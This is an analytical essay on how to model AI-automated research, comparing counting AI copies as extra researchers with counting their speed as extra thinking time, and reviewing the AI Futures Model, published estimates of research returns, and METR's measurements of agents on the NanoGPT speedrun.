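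Whether the difference matters in practice depends on how much automation raises the ceiling compared with how much it raises the number of researchers. Suppose a laboratory's tools could support ten human workforces before automation, and the laboratory then switches to AI copies equal to 2,000 workforces. If the ceiling rises a hundredfold, to 1,000 workforces, half the copies have nothing useful to do on the first day. If it rises a thousandfold, to 10,000, the number of copies can grow fivefold before reaching it.

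If the ceiling then stays where it is, the copies could reach it in well under a year, because methods would need to improve only fivefold at the rates Chan and colleagues expect. If the ceiling keeps rising as A^0.5, the copies don't reach it until methods have improved 25-fold, and if it rises as A^0.75, methods have to improve 625-fold. A large jump in the ceiling followed by even a moderate rise could therefore postpone the limit until well after AI systems had become far more capable than today's. Trammell's argument is stronger as an objection to extrapolating the standard model forever than as a prediction about the first year of automated research.

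The ceiling's past growth may also be a poor guide to how fast it will rise. While researchers were scarce, laboratories had less reason to develop ways of coordinating enormous numbers of them. Once the ceiling holds a laboratory back, better coordination tools become more valuable than more efficient methods, which would mainly provide more copies with nothing to do. The laboratory would shift effort to those tools, and the ceiling might rise faster than before. It might still rise too slowly, because finding the tools also takes experiments and several rounds of work.

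The ceiling applies less directly to gains that don't come from running more copies. Trammell notes that each AI system could become more intelligent over time and develop better research judgement much faster than people do. In the six-choice example, researchers who could rule out eight of the ten options for each choice in advance would need only 64 experiments, instead of a million, to test every remaining combination in one round.

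Trammell also expects more variety among copies in the long run, though he regards their shared biases as a severe limitation today. He suspects that Einstein and Niels Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. Neural networks are easier to change than brains, so laboratories should eventually be able to train copies that differ more than human colleagues do. This would raise the ceiling itself, because researchers who think differently are less likely to make the same plan.

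Another advantage of automated researchers is that they presumably won't leave to found a competitor. Some growth models imply that this could greatly speed up technological development.

### Thinking speed under the ceiling

A limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once makes the speed of each one more valuable. AutomatedCorp's chips allow it to run either 2,500 human workforces at human speed or 50 human workforces at 50 times that speed. Suppose, for illustration, that progress rises as the number of copies to the power 0.7 and as their thinking speed to the power 0.4. Without a ceiling, the laboratory should choose the slow copies:

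2,500^0.7 ≈ 239, against 50^0.7 · 50^0.4 ≈ 74

If only 50 workforces can usefully work together, the slow copies achieve 50^0.7, or about 15. The fast copies still achieve 74, so the laboratory should now choose the fast copies.

The reversal appears only if the modeller treats speed and number separately. A modeller who first converts each fast copy into 50 researchers would enter 2,500 workforces in both cases, apply the ceiling to both, and find no difference. Anyone who uses a ceiling therefore has to specify whether it limits the number of researchers or the total amount of thinking.

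It makes sense to apply the coordination part of the ceiling to the number of researchers, because fifty colleagues who think 50 times faster also read each other's notes and settle disagreements 50 times faster, and each has no more people to keep up with than before. Some work also seems to need one mind for a long time. The forum question *how to parallelize inherently serial theory work*, about AI alignment research, takes two examples from the AI researcher Nate Soares: Einstein's general theory of relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry. Soares says this kind of work needs a researcher to withdraw for a handful of years in a row. At 50 times human speed, five years of thought would take 37 days, whereas more copies at human speed might not shorten the five years at all.

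Waiting for experiments limits fast thinkers too. In the robot factory, engineers who thought a thousand times faster could plan each change almost immediately, but they would still have to install it and run the line to see whether it worked. A fast copy's thinking is also a sequence of computations, each of which depends on the one before, so adding chips can't speed it up indefinitely.

Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes the limit in terms of generation time, which is how long it takes for an AI system to help build a better one. Growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. Automation may first shorten the generation time from human speed to machine speed, and progress would accelerate while it did. If the generation time then can't get any shorter, the paper predicts that growth would become exponential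 again, but at a much faster rate than people could sustain.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, calculates the corresponding limit when there is a fixed delay before an improvement returns as greater research ability. Let ρ be the ratio between the extra research productivity that a small improvement brings and the productivity lost because further progress has become harder. If ρ is above 1, small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next. As research throughput increases without limit, their growth rate approaches

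ln(ρ) / τ

where τ is the length of the delay. With ρ = 1.5 and a three-month delay, a small advantage grows at most 1.5-fold every three months, or about fivefold a year, however much research the laboratory does in the meantime. To exceed that rate, it has to shorten the cycle or get more out of each improvement. Burtsev adds that a laboratory may not even reach this limit, because difficulties in coordinating parallel work could hold it back first.

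## How much the choice changes the predicted speed-up

AutomatedCorp, the imaginary laboratory with 50 times the staff thinking 50 times as fast, makes a convenient test case for the two ways of modelling AI researchers. A modeller who counts heads multiplies the two numbers first and then applies the parallel exponent, which gives a labour input of

(N·s)^λ

A modeller who treats speed as extra thinking time applies the exponent only to the number of copies:

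s·N^λ

Dividing the thinking-time input by the headcount input leaves s^(1−λ). For N = 50 and s = 50, the results are:

| λ | Headcount, (N·s)^λ | Thinking time, s·N^λ | Ratio, s^(1−λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 239 | 773 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 354 | 7.1 |
| 0.4 | 23 | 239 | 10.5 |

N, the size of the workforce, cancels out of the ratio, so it doesn't affect how much the two formulas differ. A million copies at human speed give the same input under either formula. The gap comes entirely from speed and widens as λ falls.

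The two modellers really disagree about a simpler case, in which today's staff think 50 times faster and nobody joins them. Their labour input is 50 on the thinking-time view, but only 4.8 on the headcount view with λ at 0.4.

When a reader suggested that crowding might cancel much of AutomatedCorp's advantage, Greenblatt replied that at an exponent of 0.4, 50 times as many workers would increase speed only about fivefold (50^0.4 is 4.8), but these workers also think 50 times as fast. He had picked 0.4 as about the harshest penalty he had heard of, and believed it came from studies of software engineering.

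The figure 239 appears twice in the table because counting heads and assuming mild crowding (λ = 0.7) gives the same labour input as separating out speed and assuming severe crowding (λ = 0.4). The two calculations would give different results if the laboratory changed its mix of copies and speed.

### Adding experiments to the calculation

If labour were the only input to research, the numbers in the table would be the predicted speed-ups. To include experiments, take the two inputs at λ = 0.4 and put them into the constant-elasticity function with equal weights, leaving experiment compute at today's level:

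E = [0.5 + 0.5·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

L is now the labour input, 23 or 239. The exponent λ has already reduced it for crowding, so the pace of progress is simply proportional to E. At σ = 0.5, where thinking is a poor substitute for experiments, ρ is −1 and

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/23) ≈ 1.9, against 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/239) ≈ 2.0

At σ = 1 the function becomes a square root:

√23 ≈ 4.8, against √239 ≈ 15

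At σ = 2, ρ is 0.5 and

(0.5 + 0.5·√23)² ≈ 8, against (0.5 + 0.5·√239)² ≈ 68

| σ | Speed-up, headcount | Speed-up, thinking time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.04 |
| 0.8 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 4.8 | 15 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 8 | 68 | 8.1 |

These speed-ups are illustrative, since nobody has established that the weights are equal or that λ is 0.4. But they show that the choice matters only when thinking can substitute for experiments. At σ = 0.5, a tenfold difference in labour input has almost no effect on the speed-up, because both labour inputs are far beyond the point where experiments hold research back. At σ = 2, most of the tenfold difference carries through to the speed-up.

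The effect of this choice on AutomatedCorp's predicted speed-up depends on which of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of σ is used. If σ is near zero, the choice makes no difference. If σ is 2.58, the predicted speed-up is about 9 when automation is modelled only as more researchers and about 82 when thinking speed is modelled separately.

A smaller workforce can be more sensitive to the choice, even when σ is low. With 3 times the copies at 3 times the speed and λ = 0.4, the labour input is 2.4 if the extra speed is counted as more researchers and 4.7 if it is counted as more thinking time. At σ = 0.5 these inputs give speed-ups of 1.4 and 1.65. The difference is about 17 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for the full AutomatedCorp, because the smaller workforce is some way below the ceiling of 2 and extra thinking still helps it.

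### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model, which the AI 2027 forecasters published in December 2025 and have since revised several times, has separate inputs for coding labour, experiment compute and research judgement. It also distinguishes parallel labour from serial labour.

The model starts with coding, which it divides into many tasks. For task i it adds up the work of people and AI:

G_i = H_i + η_i·C_i

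H_i is the number of human programmers on the task, C_i is the inference compute the laboratory spends on it, and η_i is the amount of coding done per unit of that compute, which is zero until AI can do the task. The model then averages over the tasks with an elasticity of substitution of only a third, so the tasks with the least labour limit the total. The result, L, is the laboratory's parallel coding labour.

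The next step raises L to the power 0.5 to convert it into serial labour. According to AI Futures, the serial multiplier is roughly the square root of the parallel one, so a laboratory needs about a hundred times as many programmers to match a tenfold gain in speed.

Serial labour and experiment compute K then combine in a constant-elasticity function:

X = [a·K^(0.65ρ) + (1 − a)·L^(0.5ρ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = −0.155

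X is experiment throughput, the rate at which the laboratory completes experiments. The exponent of 0.65 means extra compute has diminishing returns too, so ten times as many chips count as about 4.5 times as many. A ρ of −0.155 corresponds to a σ of about 0.87, which is low enough to cap what coding labour can do. The forecasters are very unsure how high the cap is, and their 90 per cent interval for the pace of research with unlimited coding labour runs from 2 to 201.

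Research judgement T multiplies throughput, and research effort goes into a law of motion like the one economists use:

E = T·X

dA/dt = A^(1−β)·E

With these exponents and equal weights, AutomatedCorp's labour input is 50 on the headcount view, which raises its throughput 5.3-fold, and 354 on the thinking-time view, which raises it 9.9-fold. So at a σ of 0.87, the choice still changes the predicted speed-up by a factor of nearly two.

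The model's own equations follow the headcount view. AI coding enters G_i in the same unit as human programmers, and the exponent of 0.5 applies to the total. Many slow copies and a few fast ones therefore have the same effect if they do the same amount of coding. "Serial labour" is the speed equivalent of a given amount of parallel labour, and the model has no separate input for how fast an AI programmer works. Kokotajlo wrote in December that he wanted to think more about serial bottlenecks, because the model assumes that experiment compute will be the constraint.

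The distinction also affects how survey answers should enter the model. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, cite an April 2026 survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated their gain from AI at fourfold on average. If the staff meant that AI was worth having four times as many programmers, the serial gain is 2. If they meant that they coded four times as fast, it would take 16 times as many programmers to match that speed. The model's coding uplift is a parallel gain. In the median case it reaches 32 when AI can replace the whole coding staff, which is equivalent to a serial gain of 5.7.

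### Research judgement as a separate input

In the December version, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile got 3.7 times as much out of each experiment as the median researcher. In August 2026, Lifland raised this to 4 and the rate at which AI judgement improves with general capability from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale. The AI Futures Project attributed both changes to a forthcoming test of research judgement from another group. Halstead used 4.35 and 2.69, and Kokotajlo kept his values at 4 and 3. The August list of changes doesn't include the exponent of 0.5 on parallel labour.

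Because judgement multiplies the whole of X, its effect doesn't shrink when experiments are scarce. If AutomatedCorp replaced median researchers with people at the 99.9th percentile, a judgement factor of 4 would raise its speed-ups in the model from 5.3 and 9.9 to about 21 and 39. In this calculation, going from median to excellent judgement changes the speed-up more than switching from counting researchers to counting thinking time.

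This is also a good reason not to convert judgement into extra workers. AI Futures criticise an earlier Forethought model for expressing every gain in parallel workers, which they consider a much less natural unit than the quality of judgement. The constant-elasticity function supports this criticism because, with the ceiling of 2 at σ = 0.5, no number of extra workers can match a fourfold gain in judgement.

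The predicted speed-up also depends on where judgement enters the equation. *TasteVal* (2026), a study that compares the experimental judgement of AI systems with that of human experts, treats better judgement as getting more progress out of each unit of experiment compute, so it multiplies K instead of E in the function above. For a human laboratory with σ = 0.5 and equal weights, quadrupling K raises the pace only 1.6-fold, because labour limits the gain. With AutomatedCorp's labour input of 239, the same fourfold improvement raises the pace about fourfold whether it enters through K or E, because experiments are almost the only constraint.

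### How the model has fared in 2026

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecast for full coding automation earlier, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than the forecasters expected. In August the forecasters added the time a laboratory needs to train a new model before it benefits from a better method. The original equations lacked this delay, and including it made the fastest forecasts less likely. In a quarter of the simulations for his personal forecast, Halstead also set a six-month minimum on the time from full coding automation to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. He did this to allow for sequential steps that nobody has thought of.

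In November, METR estimated how much AI had accelerated progress at Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take the estimate to imply a 1.7-fold speed-up. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

The forecasters stress that speeding up progress 1.7-fold is a much bigger achievement than making employees 1.7 times as productive. In the equations, with equal weights and no change in judgement or experiment compute, a 1.7-fold speed-up requires about 3 times as much serial labour, which takes about 9 times as many programmers working in parallel. If AI also improved the choice of experiments, the laboratory would need less labour by either measure. The forecasters looked for the error in their parameters and in the structure of the model, but came to no strong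 conclusions.

A much smaller model gives another view of the same inputs. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa cuts the 33 parameters of the AI Futures Model to 8. His research output is

(L/(1 − f))^α · C^ζ

where L is now human labour, f is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and C is compute. His ranges imply an α between about 0.1 and 0.35, so even a hundredfold increase in effective labour raises output only 1.6-fold to 5-fold.

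Kwa calculates compute per researcher in two ways. When he counts each human or AI coder as one worker, the ratio falls in his average simulation because automation adds coders faster than the laboratory adds chips. By this measure, the laboratory looks short of chips. The ratio rises in the same simulation after he applies the exponents to labour and compute, which makes the laboratory look short of serial labour instead.

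Kwa also sets σ to 1, which removes the ceiling. He argues that this hardly matters because the ratio of effective labour to compute changes only 10-fold to 100-fold over the period he models. He is right at the lower end of that range. With equal weights, a tenfold increase in labour input gives a speed-up of 3.2 at σ = 1 and 2.9 at the AI Futures value. A hundredfold increase gives 10 and 6.7, a noticeable gap.

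His forecast dates depend mostly on how fast ideas get harder to find and how quickly better AI takes over more tasks. The relative weight of labour and compute has a modest effect, since he expects both to grow quickly. The two tables above hold experiment compute at today's level, so they overstate how much the treatment of labour matters for a laboratory that keeps buying chips.

### More copies or faster ones on the same chips

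A laboratory with a fixed amount of inference compute must run fewer copies of a model to make each one think faster. On the headcount view, only the total amount of thought counts, so the laboratory should choose the speed that produces the most tokens overall, while on the thinking-time view it should be willing to accept fewer tokens in exchange for speed.

Speed does cost extra. To produce each token, chips have to read the model's parameters from memory, and a single reading can serve many copies at once. A laboratory can get faster answers by having the chips serve fewer copies at a time, but then fewer copies share the cost of each reading. If doubling the speed multiplies the cost of a token by c, the laboratory can afford only 1/(2c) times as many copies. Its labour input, s·N^λ, changes by a factor of 2/(2c)^λ, so the doubling is worthwhile if

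c < 2^(1/λ − 1)

If λ is 1, the laboratory should pay nothing extra per token. It should pay up to 35 per cent more at λ = 0.7, up to twice as much at λ = 0.5, and up to 2.8 times as much at λ = 0.4.

This calculation ignores the time researchers spend waiting for results. When experiments are long, faster copies spend more of their time waiting, so running more copies on different projects could be better. An earlier example gave copies an exponent of 0.7 and speed an exponent of 0.4 for such a case. The formula s·N^λ can't represent it, because speed always has the larger exponent when λ is below 1. But a waiting AI wastes less than a waiting person, because the laboratory can save the copy's notes, run another copy on the same chips, and reload the notes when the result arrives.

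Hardware also limits how fast a single copy can think. One forum writer first claimed that language models could run 30,000 times as fast as human speech, then cut the figure to about 100 after Greenblatt pointed out an error. The revised estimate assumes that a 2025 model needs 1 to 10 milliseconds per token, or 100 to 1,000 tokens a second.

Whether that is fast enough for AutomatedCorp depends on how many tokens it takes to match an hour of human thought. Working around the clock accounts for a factor of three in the 50-fold speed, so the copies have to think about 17 times as fast as a person at work. At Epoch AI's rate for human thought, 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, that takes about 140 tokens a second, which is within the range of the hardware estimate. But GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to a million tokens for an hour's worth of human work on METR's software tasks. At 17 times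 human speed, it would need about 460 to 4,600 tokens a second, and most of those speeds are out of reach on the same hardware estimate. So a model that produces text very quickly may still be a fairly slow researcher if it needs many more words than a person to reach the same result.

Work at night and at weekends counts as speed because s measures hours of human thought per hour of clock time. If an experiment finishes at two in the morning, a copy can read the result at once and have the next experiment ready by morning. People could cover the same hours in three shifts, but each shift would have to explain its half-finished ideas to the next. Treating the threefold gain from these extra hours as more staff instead of more speed would give AutomatedCorp 150 times the copies at about 17 times the speed. At λ = 0.4, its labour input would then fall from 239 to 124, although it would do the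 same work at the same times.

### Mapping which steps depend on which

Both formulas use one exponent to describe how well research divides among many people. A commenter in the discussion of AutomatedCorp proposed replacing it with a map of the research, with arrows from each step to the steps that need its result. The commenter thought people disagreed mostly because they pictured this map differently. If the map is deep and narrow, most steps have to wait for others, and changing the number or speed of workers does little because a few slow steps limit the overall speed. If it is wide, a laboratory that can pay for the compute can work around any slow step.

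For example, a map of a project's steps might show 1,000 days of work for one researcher, with a longest chain of dependent steps that takes 50 days. Five researchers would need at least 200 days, ten at least 100, and twenty at least 50. Adding more researchers can't bring the time below 50 days, because the steps in the chain have to be done in order. If the work divides perfectly, 50 times as many researchers would finish the project in 50 days, four times as fast as the original five. The original five thinking 50 times faster would finish it in four days.

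A modeller who saw only the fourfold gain from the larger staff would infer a λ of 0.35, but the map implies a λ of 1 up to twenty researchers and zero after that. The map can also include experiments, which faster thinking doesn't shorten. If experiments take 20 of the 50 days in the chain, no staff can finish in less than 20 days, however fast they think.

Greenblatt was sceptical that such toy models would add much. He preferred to look at how far laboratories already divide up AI research and at what economists usually find for parallel work. He noted separately that AI systems might coordinate notably better than people. He seems right to doubt the models' value for prediction. Nobody has a map of the research steps, so a modeller would have to replace one exponent with many guesses about how many steps there are and how they connect. Researchers also discover many of the steps only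 when an experiment fails or gives a surprising result.

But the sources Greenblatt prefers can't settle the question for AutomatedCorp either, because they cover only workforces of ordinary size. In the example, data from teams of five and ten would not show the limit at twenty.

*Pseudocode for the model*, the draft simulation of research teams, partly maps which research steps must follow others. A team has to complete the steps of each experiment in order, but it can run up to three experiments at once and prepare another while it waits.

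That overlap increases the speed-up from faster thinking. In the earlier example, where each experiment takes six days of thinking and four days of running, a human team that overlaps its experiments finishes one every six days. If the team thinks 50 times faster, it is soon waiting on three experiments at once and finishes about three every four days. This is a speed-up of about 4.4, compared with 2.4 for a team that runs one experiment at a time, but it also requires about 4.4 times as much experiment compute as the human team.

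In the draft, however, no experiment depends on another, so teams can draw them in any order from a pool of 10,000. The simulation can therefore show how much a team gains from speed within each experiment, but it leaves out the long chains in which one discovery has to come before the next.

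## What has been measured

Historical data on research help estimate λ, the exponent on the number of researchers. They can't directly show the return to faster thinking, because people's thinking speed has hardly changed.

A laboratory can run the same AI model at different speeds, or run different numbers of copies, and compare the results. It cannot change the speed of human researchers in this way. Most of the published measurements, however, vary the agents' budget, which mixes the effects of speed and number of copies.

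### Estimating λ from published papers

Chan and colleagues take their value of λ from Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Ho and Whitfill fitted the law of motion to computer vision, language models, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. They measured research effort by the number of papers published in each field each year. (Chan and colleagues describe the measure as the number of different authors.) Ho and Whitfill measured progress using existing estimates of how fast better methods had reduced the computing power needed for a given result.

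The central estimates, averaged over the three fields, are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for the difficulty parameter β. The central estimates of the ratio of λ to β are between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 per cent interval for this ratio is 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, and 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71 for the other two fields.

λ on its own is even less certain than the ratio. Ho and Whitfill had only one average growth rate of progress for each field, and they assumed that progress had been steady. Since steady growth determines only the ratio, a λ of 0.70 with a β of 0.505 would fit the same history. If the number of researchers rises tenfold on the day of automation, the pace rises 25-fold at λ = 1.40 and fivefold at λ = 0.70. Ho and Whitfill themselves call an exponent above 1 unrealistic. They hope that the ratio is reasonably accurate even though the data can't pin down its two parts.

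The ratio has its own problems. A count of language papers leaves out ideas from other fields, such as the transformer's residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and owe a lot to work in computer vision. The rate of progress is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates for language models ranging from threefold to tenfold a year, and using the highest instead of the lowest would roughly double the ratio.

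### Why an exponent above 1 is hard to believe

With λ at 1.40, a field that grows a hundredfold makes progress 631 times as fast, so the average researcher achieves more than six times as much as before. A larger field can support more specialists, who can use each other's results, so some gain per researcher is possible. But larger fields also duplicate more work, and the gain from specialists would have to outweigh that duplication many times over.

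For identical copies of an AI system, there is a further reason to doubt it. Suppose a laboratory can either make 50 copies of its whole staff or make the staff think 50 times as fast, with the same chips for experiments in both cases. The fast staff could do everything the copies would do by taking each copy's work in turn. Apart from the trouble of switching between tasks, they should therefore do at least as well. But faster thinking alone can speed up progress at most 50 times, so the copies can't exceed that either, and their λ can't be above 1. (Fifty times as many *different* people might exceed it, because the newcomers would know things the original staff didn't.)

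A λ of 1.40, the published average, would also reverse the usual effect of treating speed separately. AutomatedCorp would have a labour input of about 57,000 if the modeller counted the extra speed as more researchers, and about 12,000 if it were counted as more thinking time. With this average, a model of fast AI researchers would therefore assume that adding researchers raises labour input more than speeding them up by the same factor.

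The likeliest explanation for the high estimate is that computing power grew along with the number of researchers. If a calculation leaves out compute, it credits the researchers with progress that the extra chips made possible. Ho and Whitfill's second set of estimates, which uses OpenAI's figures for 2022 to 2025, shows how large this effect can be. OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its computing spend about 3.7-fold, while methods for language models improved about threefold. As continuous growth rates, these are 0.85, 1.3 and 1.1. With staff as the only input, the ratio of λ to β would be

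1.1 / 0.85 ≈ 1.3

Ho and Whitfill give compute a weight of about two-thirds, which is their estimate of its share of research spending. The combined input then grows at 0.67 · 1.3 + 0.33 · 0.85 ≈ 1.15, and the ratio becomes

1.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.96

If β stays at 1.01, the same proportional correction would lower the average λ from 1.40 to about 1.03. This is only a rough guide, because it applies OpenAI's growth rates to estimates from other data.

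The corrected λ still assumes that researchers and compute grow together. If a laboratory adds AI researchers but no experiment compute, only labour grows, and labour accounts for one-third of the input. Ho and Whitfill therefore divide all their ratios by three for this case, assuming that σ, the elasticity of substitution between thinking and compute, is 1. Doing the same to the corrected λ gives about 0.34.

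Weighting the inputs may not remove the whole effect. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have gained less from scale-dependent methods such as the transformer. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the methods that help most at large scale also need the most compute to discover and test.

Other errors make the ratio too low. Staff and compute have probably grown more slowly at universities than at AI companies. Including universities would lower the measured growth in research effort, so the same progress would imply a higher return. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as better software for letting a model use tools. But the case against a λ above 1 for identical copies doesn't depend on which of these errors is larger.

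### Short attempts and long ones

Tests that give people and AI agents the same task and vary the budget offer more direct evidence. RE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark of AI research tasks, is the best-known example. METR's *Expenditure Horizon* (2026) notes that agents did better than people at small budgets and worse at large ones in both RE-Bench and PaperBench, a 2025 benchmark.

According to developers' reports that Cunningham and colleagues summarise, models released in 2026 generally beat people on optimisation problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours. On tasks with a clear score, the time people need to overtake models has therefore risen from less than a working day to more than a working week. The same models still fail most of the complex debugging problems.

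METR explains the pattern in the older tests with an "apple-picking" model, in which agents find easy improvements cheaply but can't find the harder ones at all. Without that limit, a laboratory whose agent does better than a person on a budget of $1,000 should be able to run the agent twice and get twice the gain.

For example, a program might have 100 possible improvements, of which an agent can find only 20. If each run finds a random half of those 20, one run finds 10, two runs find 15 between them, and ten runs find almost all 20, so further runs add almost nothing. A person may take much longer on each improvement but can eventually find many of the other 80.

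Faster thinking wouldn't help this agent much either, because a long run finds only the same 20 improvements that many short runs find. The laboratory needs a more able agent. Converting a good score on a short task into a number of researchers, as the estimates of 20 million AI workers do, is therefore risky. An agent that does a day's work in a day may not be able to do a year's work in a year, and 365 copies of it may not be able to do a year's work in a day.

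Running experiments seems easier to do in parallel than coming up with ideas. In SkyPilot's test, an agent with 16 chips worked about nine times as fast as a simulated agent running one experiment at a time, which implies an exponent of about 0.8 on the number of experiments run at once. METR noticed a smaller effect after giving its agents several machines and letting them work while experiments ran. The agents waited less, used up their thinking budget about twice as fast and seemed to try slightly more ambitious work. But both comparisons give one agent more chips, and a laboratory with a fixed number of chips couldn't do that for every copy of the agent.

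### The NanoGPT speedrun

The most detailed comparison of human and AI research effort comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Contributors can change almost anything about the method, and every new record comes with its code. METR classified the first 77 records in April 2026. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors reduced the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

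Most of that speedup came from fairly ordinary work. Changes that METR rated as shallow or moderate together multiplied training speed by about 21. One record made training about 30 per cent faster mainly by switching to a newly released software library. The deeper ideas included Muon, a new optimiser (the part of the training method that adjusts the model), which was later used to train large models such as Kimi K2. Only one of the first 20 records used an idea invented for the speedrun, but a third of the later ones did.

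Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent along with a human contributor. One of these agents discovered that the program had been ignoring a setting for months. METR rated none of the four as deep, but they were similar to typical recent human records. Nobody outside the teams knows how many attempts failed, how much the agents cost or how closely people directed them.

In July, METR tried to estimate the cost of both kinds of work. It interviewed two contributors responsible for 25 records and asked about six of these in detail. The six had taken about 24 hours each and together made training 9.8 per cent faster. METR also used an AI model to estimate the hours spent on every record, then raised the estimates by 58 per cent to match the contributors' accounts. The result was about 16 hours of work for each 1 per cent improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

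The effort needed for each improvement stayed about the same while the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. In the law of motion, this implies that β was close to zero for that period. METR doubts that β would stay close to zero over a wider range. The contributors said they had become better at finding improvements while the remaining ones had become harder to find, and that the two effects roughly cancelled out.

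The whole competition up to April 2026 took an estimated 1,650 hours, less than one full-time employee works in a year, so it can't show how much a thousand researchers would get in one another's way. It is an example of research in which thinking matters far more than computing power. One of the two contributors told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Each had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all their records, and computing made up about a tenth of the cost of a record or less.

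They spent most of their time on ideas that failed. One contributor also reported spending about 500 hours over a year thinking and talking about the speedrun, which METR's estimate leaves out. That adds about 28 hours for each of his 18 records, more than the average he and the other contributor gave for the work itself. Researchers who thought 50 times faster would save nearly all of this time. They would save much less at a leading laboratory, where compute makes up more than half of research spending and a training run can take months rather than minutes.

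### What $10,000 of agent work achieved

METR then gave six AI models the same task, starting from a record set in March 2026. Each had 32 H100 chips, up to five days and a budget of about $10,000. The apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5 per cent faster and GPT-5.5 about 1 per cent. At 16 hours per 1 per cent, a human contributor would need about 24 hours of work, or three working days, to match what Opus 4.8 achieved with up to five days of round-the-clock work.

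METR defines an agent's *expenditure horizon* as the budget at which people become better value than the agent. It calculated this horizon for three prices of human work because that price is so uncertain. Dividing each horizon by the corresponding price shows how much the agent had achieved by that point.

| Assumed price of a 1% improvement by people | Opus 4.8: horizon | Opus 4.8: improvement by then | GPT-5.5: horizon | GPT-5.5: improvement by then |
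|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.3% | $2,300 | 0.9% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.4% | $9,400 | 0.9% |

Opus 4.8 gained almost nothing as spending rose from $3,300 to $14,400, nor did GPT-5.5 from $2,300 to $9,400. At the middle price, people would have cut training time by nearly 6 per cent for $14,400. This is what the apple-picking model predicts. To get more from these agents, a laboratory would have had to help them find other kinds of improvement rather than extend the same kind of run.

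The ideas the models tried support the same conclusion. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the program, most of which combined the same few settings in different ways. It also rewrote the code that loads the training data, which the speedrun's maintainer thought was the best idea from either model. He would have accepted about 70 per cent of the two models' changes, but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models than typical human contributions.

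METR's method probably made the agents look more expensive than they need to be. The agents had constant access to chips and ran many experiments, which accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of the cost in most runs. Cheaper experiments would bring the gains sooner, but METR doubts that they would raise the total much. Earlier AI agents had contributed some of the work behind the starting record, and they may have already found improvements that the new agents would otherwise have made. The runs also tested agents working alone, and a person working with an agent might do better than either alone. OpenAI has released GPT-6 since then, so the results describe the models of mid-2026, and later ones could do better.

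### What laboratories and their staff report

AI companies describe a much larger contribution from AI. Chan and colleagues report that AI completed 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March. Anthropic was running about 30,000 agents at once in August.

These numbers are easy to misread as speed-ups. If AI does 26 per cent of the work and people do the other 74 per cent as they did before, the laboratory does 1.35 times (100/74) as much work in total. The true figure could be higher, because AI also helps with the work people lead, or lower, if the laboratory gives agents tasks that weren't worth a person's time.

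OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding grew a hundredfold in six months. A share can't exceed 100 per cent, so it must have started at 1 per cent or less, but the growth figure doesn't establish the current share. If coding agents now use a fifth of the research compute, as AutomatedCorp's researchers do, they used only 0.2 per cent at the start. The growth suggests that OpenAI finds the agents worth running, but it measures an input to research rather than its output.

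The number of agents gives a rough check on the exponent λ. The leading laboratories together employ roughly 10,000 people, so Anthropic must have at least three agents for every member of staff. If each agent counted as a researcher, a λ of 1.40 would imply that agents have made its research at least seven times as fast, well above anything its staff report. Either most agents contribute much less than a researcher or 1.40 is too high, and probably both are true.

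Staff surveys give lower figures. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers, published in May 2026, the median reported gain from using AI was between 1.4-fold and twofold. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in April from a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Both METR and Anthropic advise caution about such answers. Only four of the 18 people Anthropic asked thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software around it.

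Anthropic also tested its models' research judgement. In the results that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Mythos Preview made better decisions about AI research than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025. Choosing better experiments can speed up research even when chips are scarce, so judgement may matter more than the number of agents. But the test didn't measure how much more progress the better decisions bring.

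### Why individual gains overstate the laboratory's speed-up

Employees may misjudge how much AI helps them. Cunningham and colleagues mention a 2025 study of software engineers that found AI made them less productive. That study used older systems, but it shows that people don't always gain from a tool they choose to use.

Output is also easier to measure than progress. At Anthropic, the amount of code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. This doesn't mean that the number of useful ideas also rose eightfold, and some of the code may go into projects that nobody would have started if code had taken more work to write.

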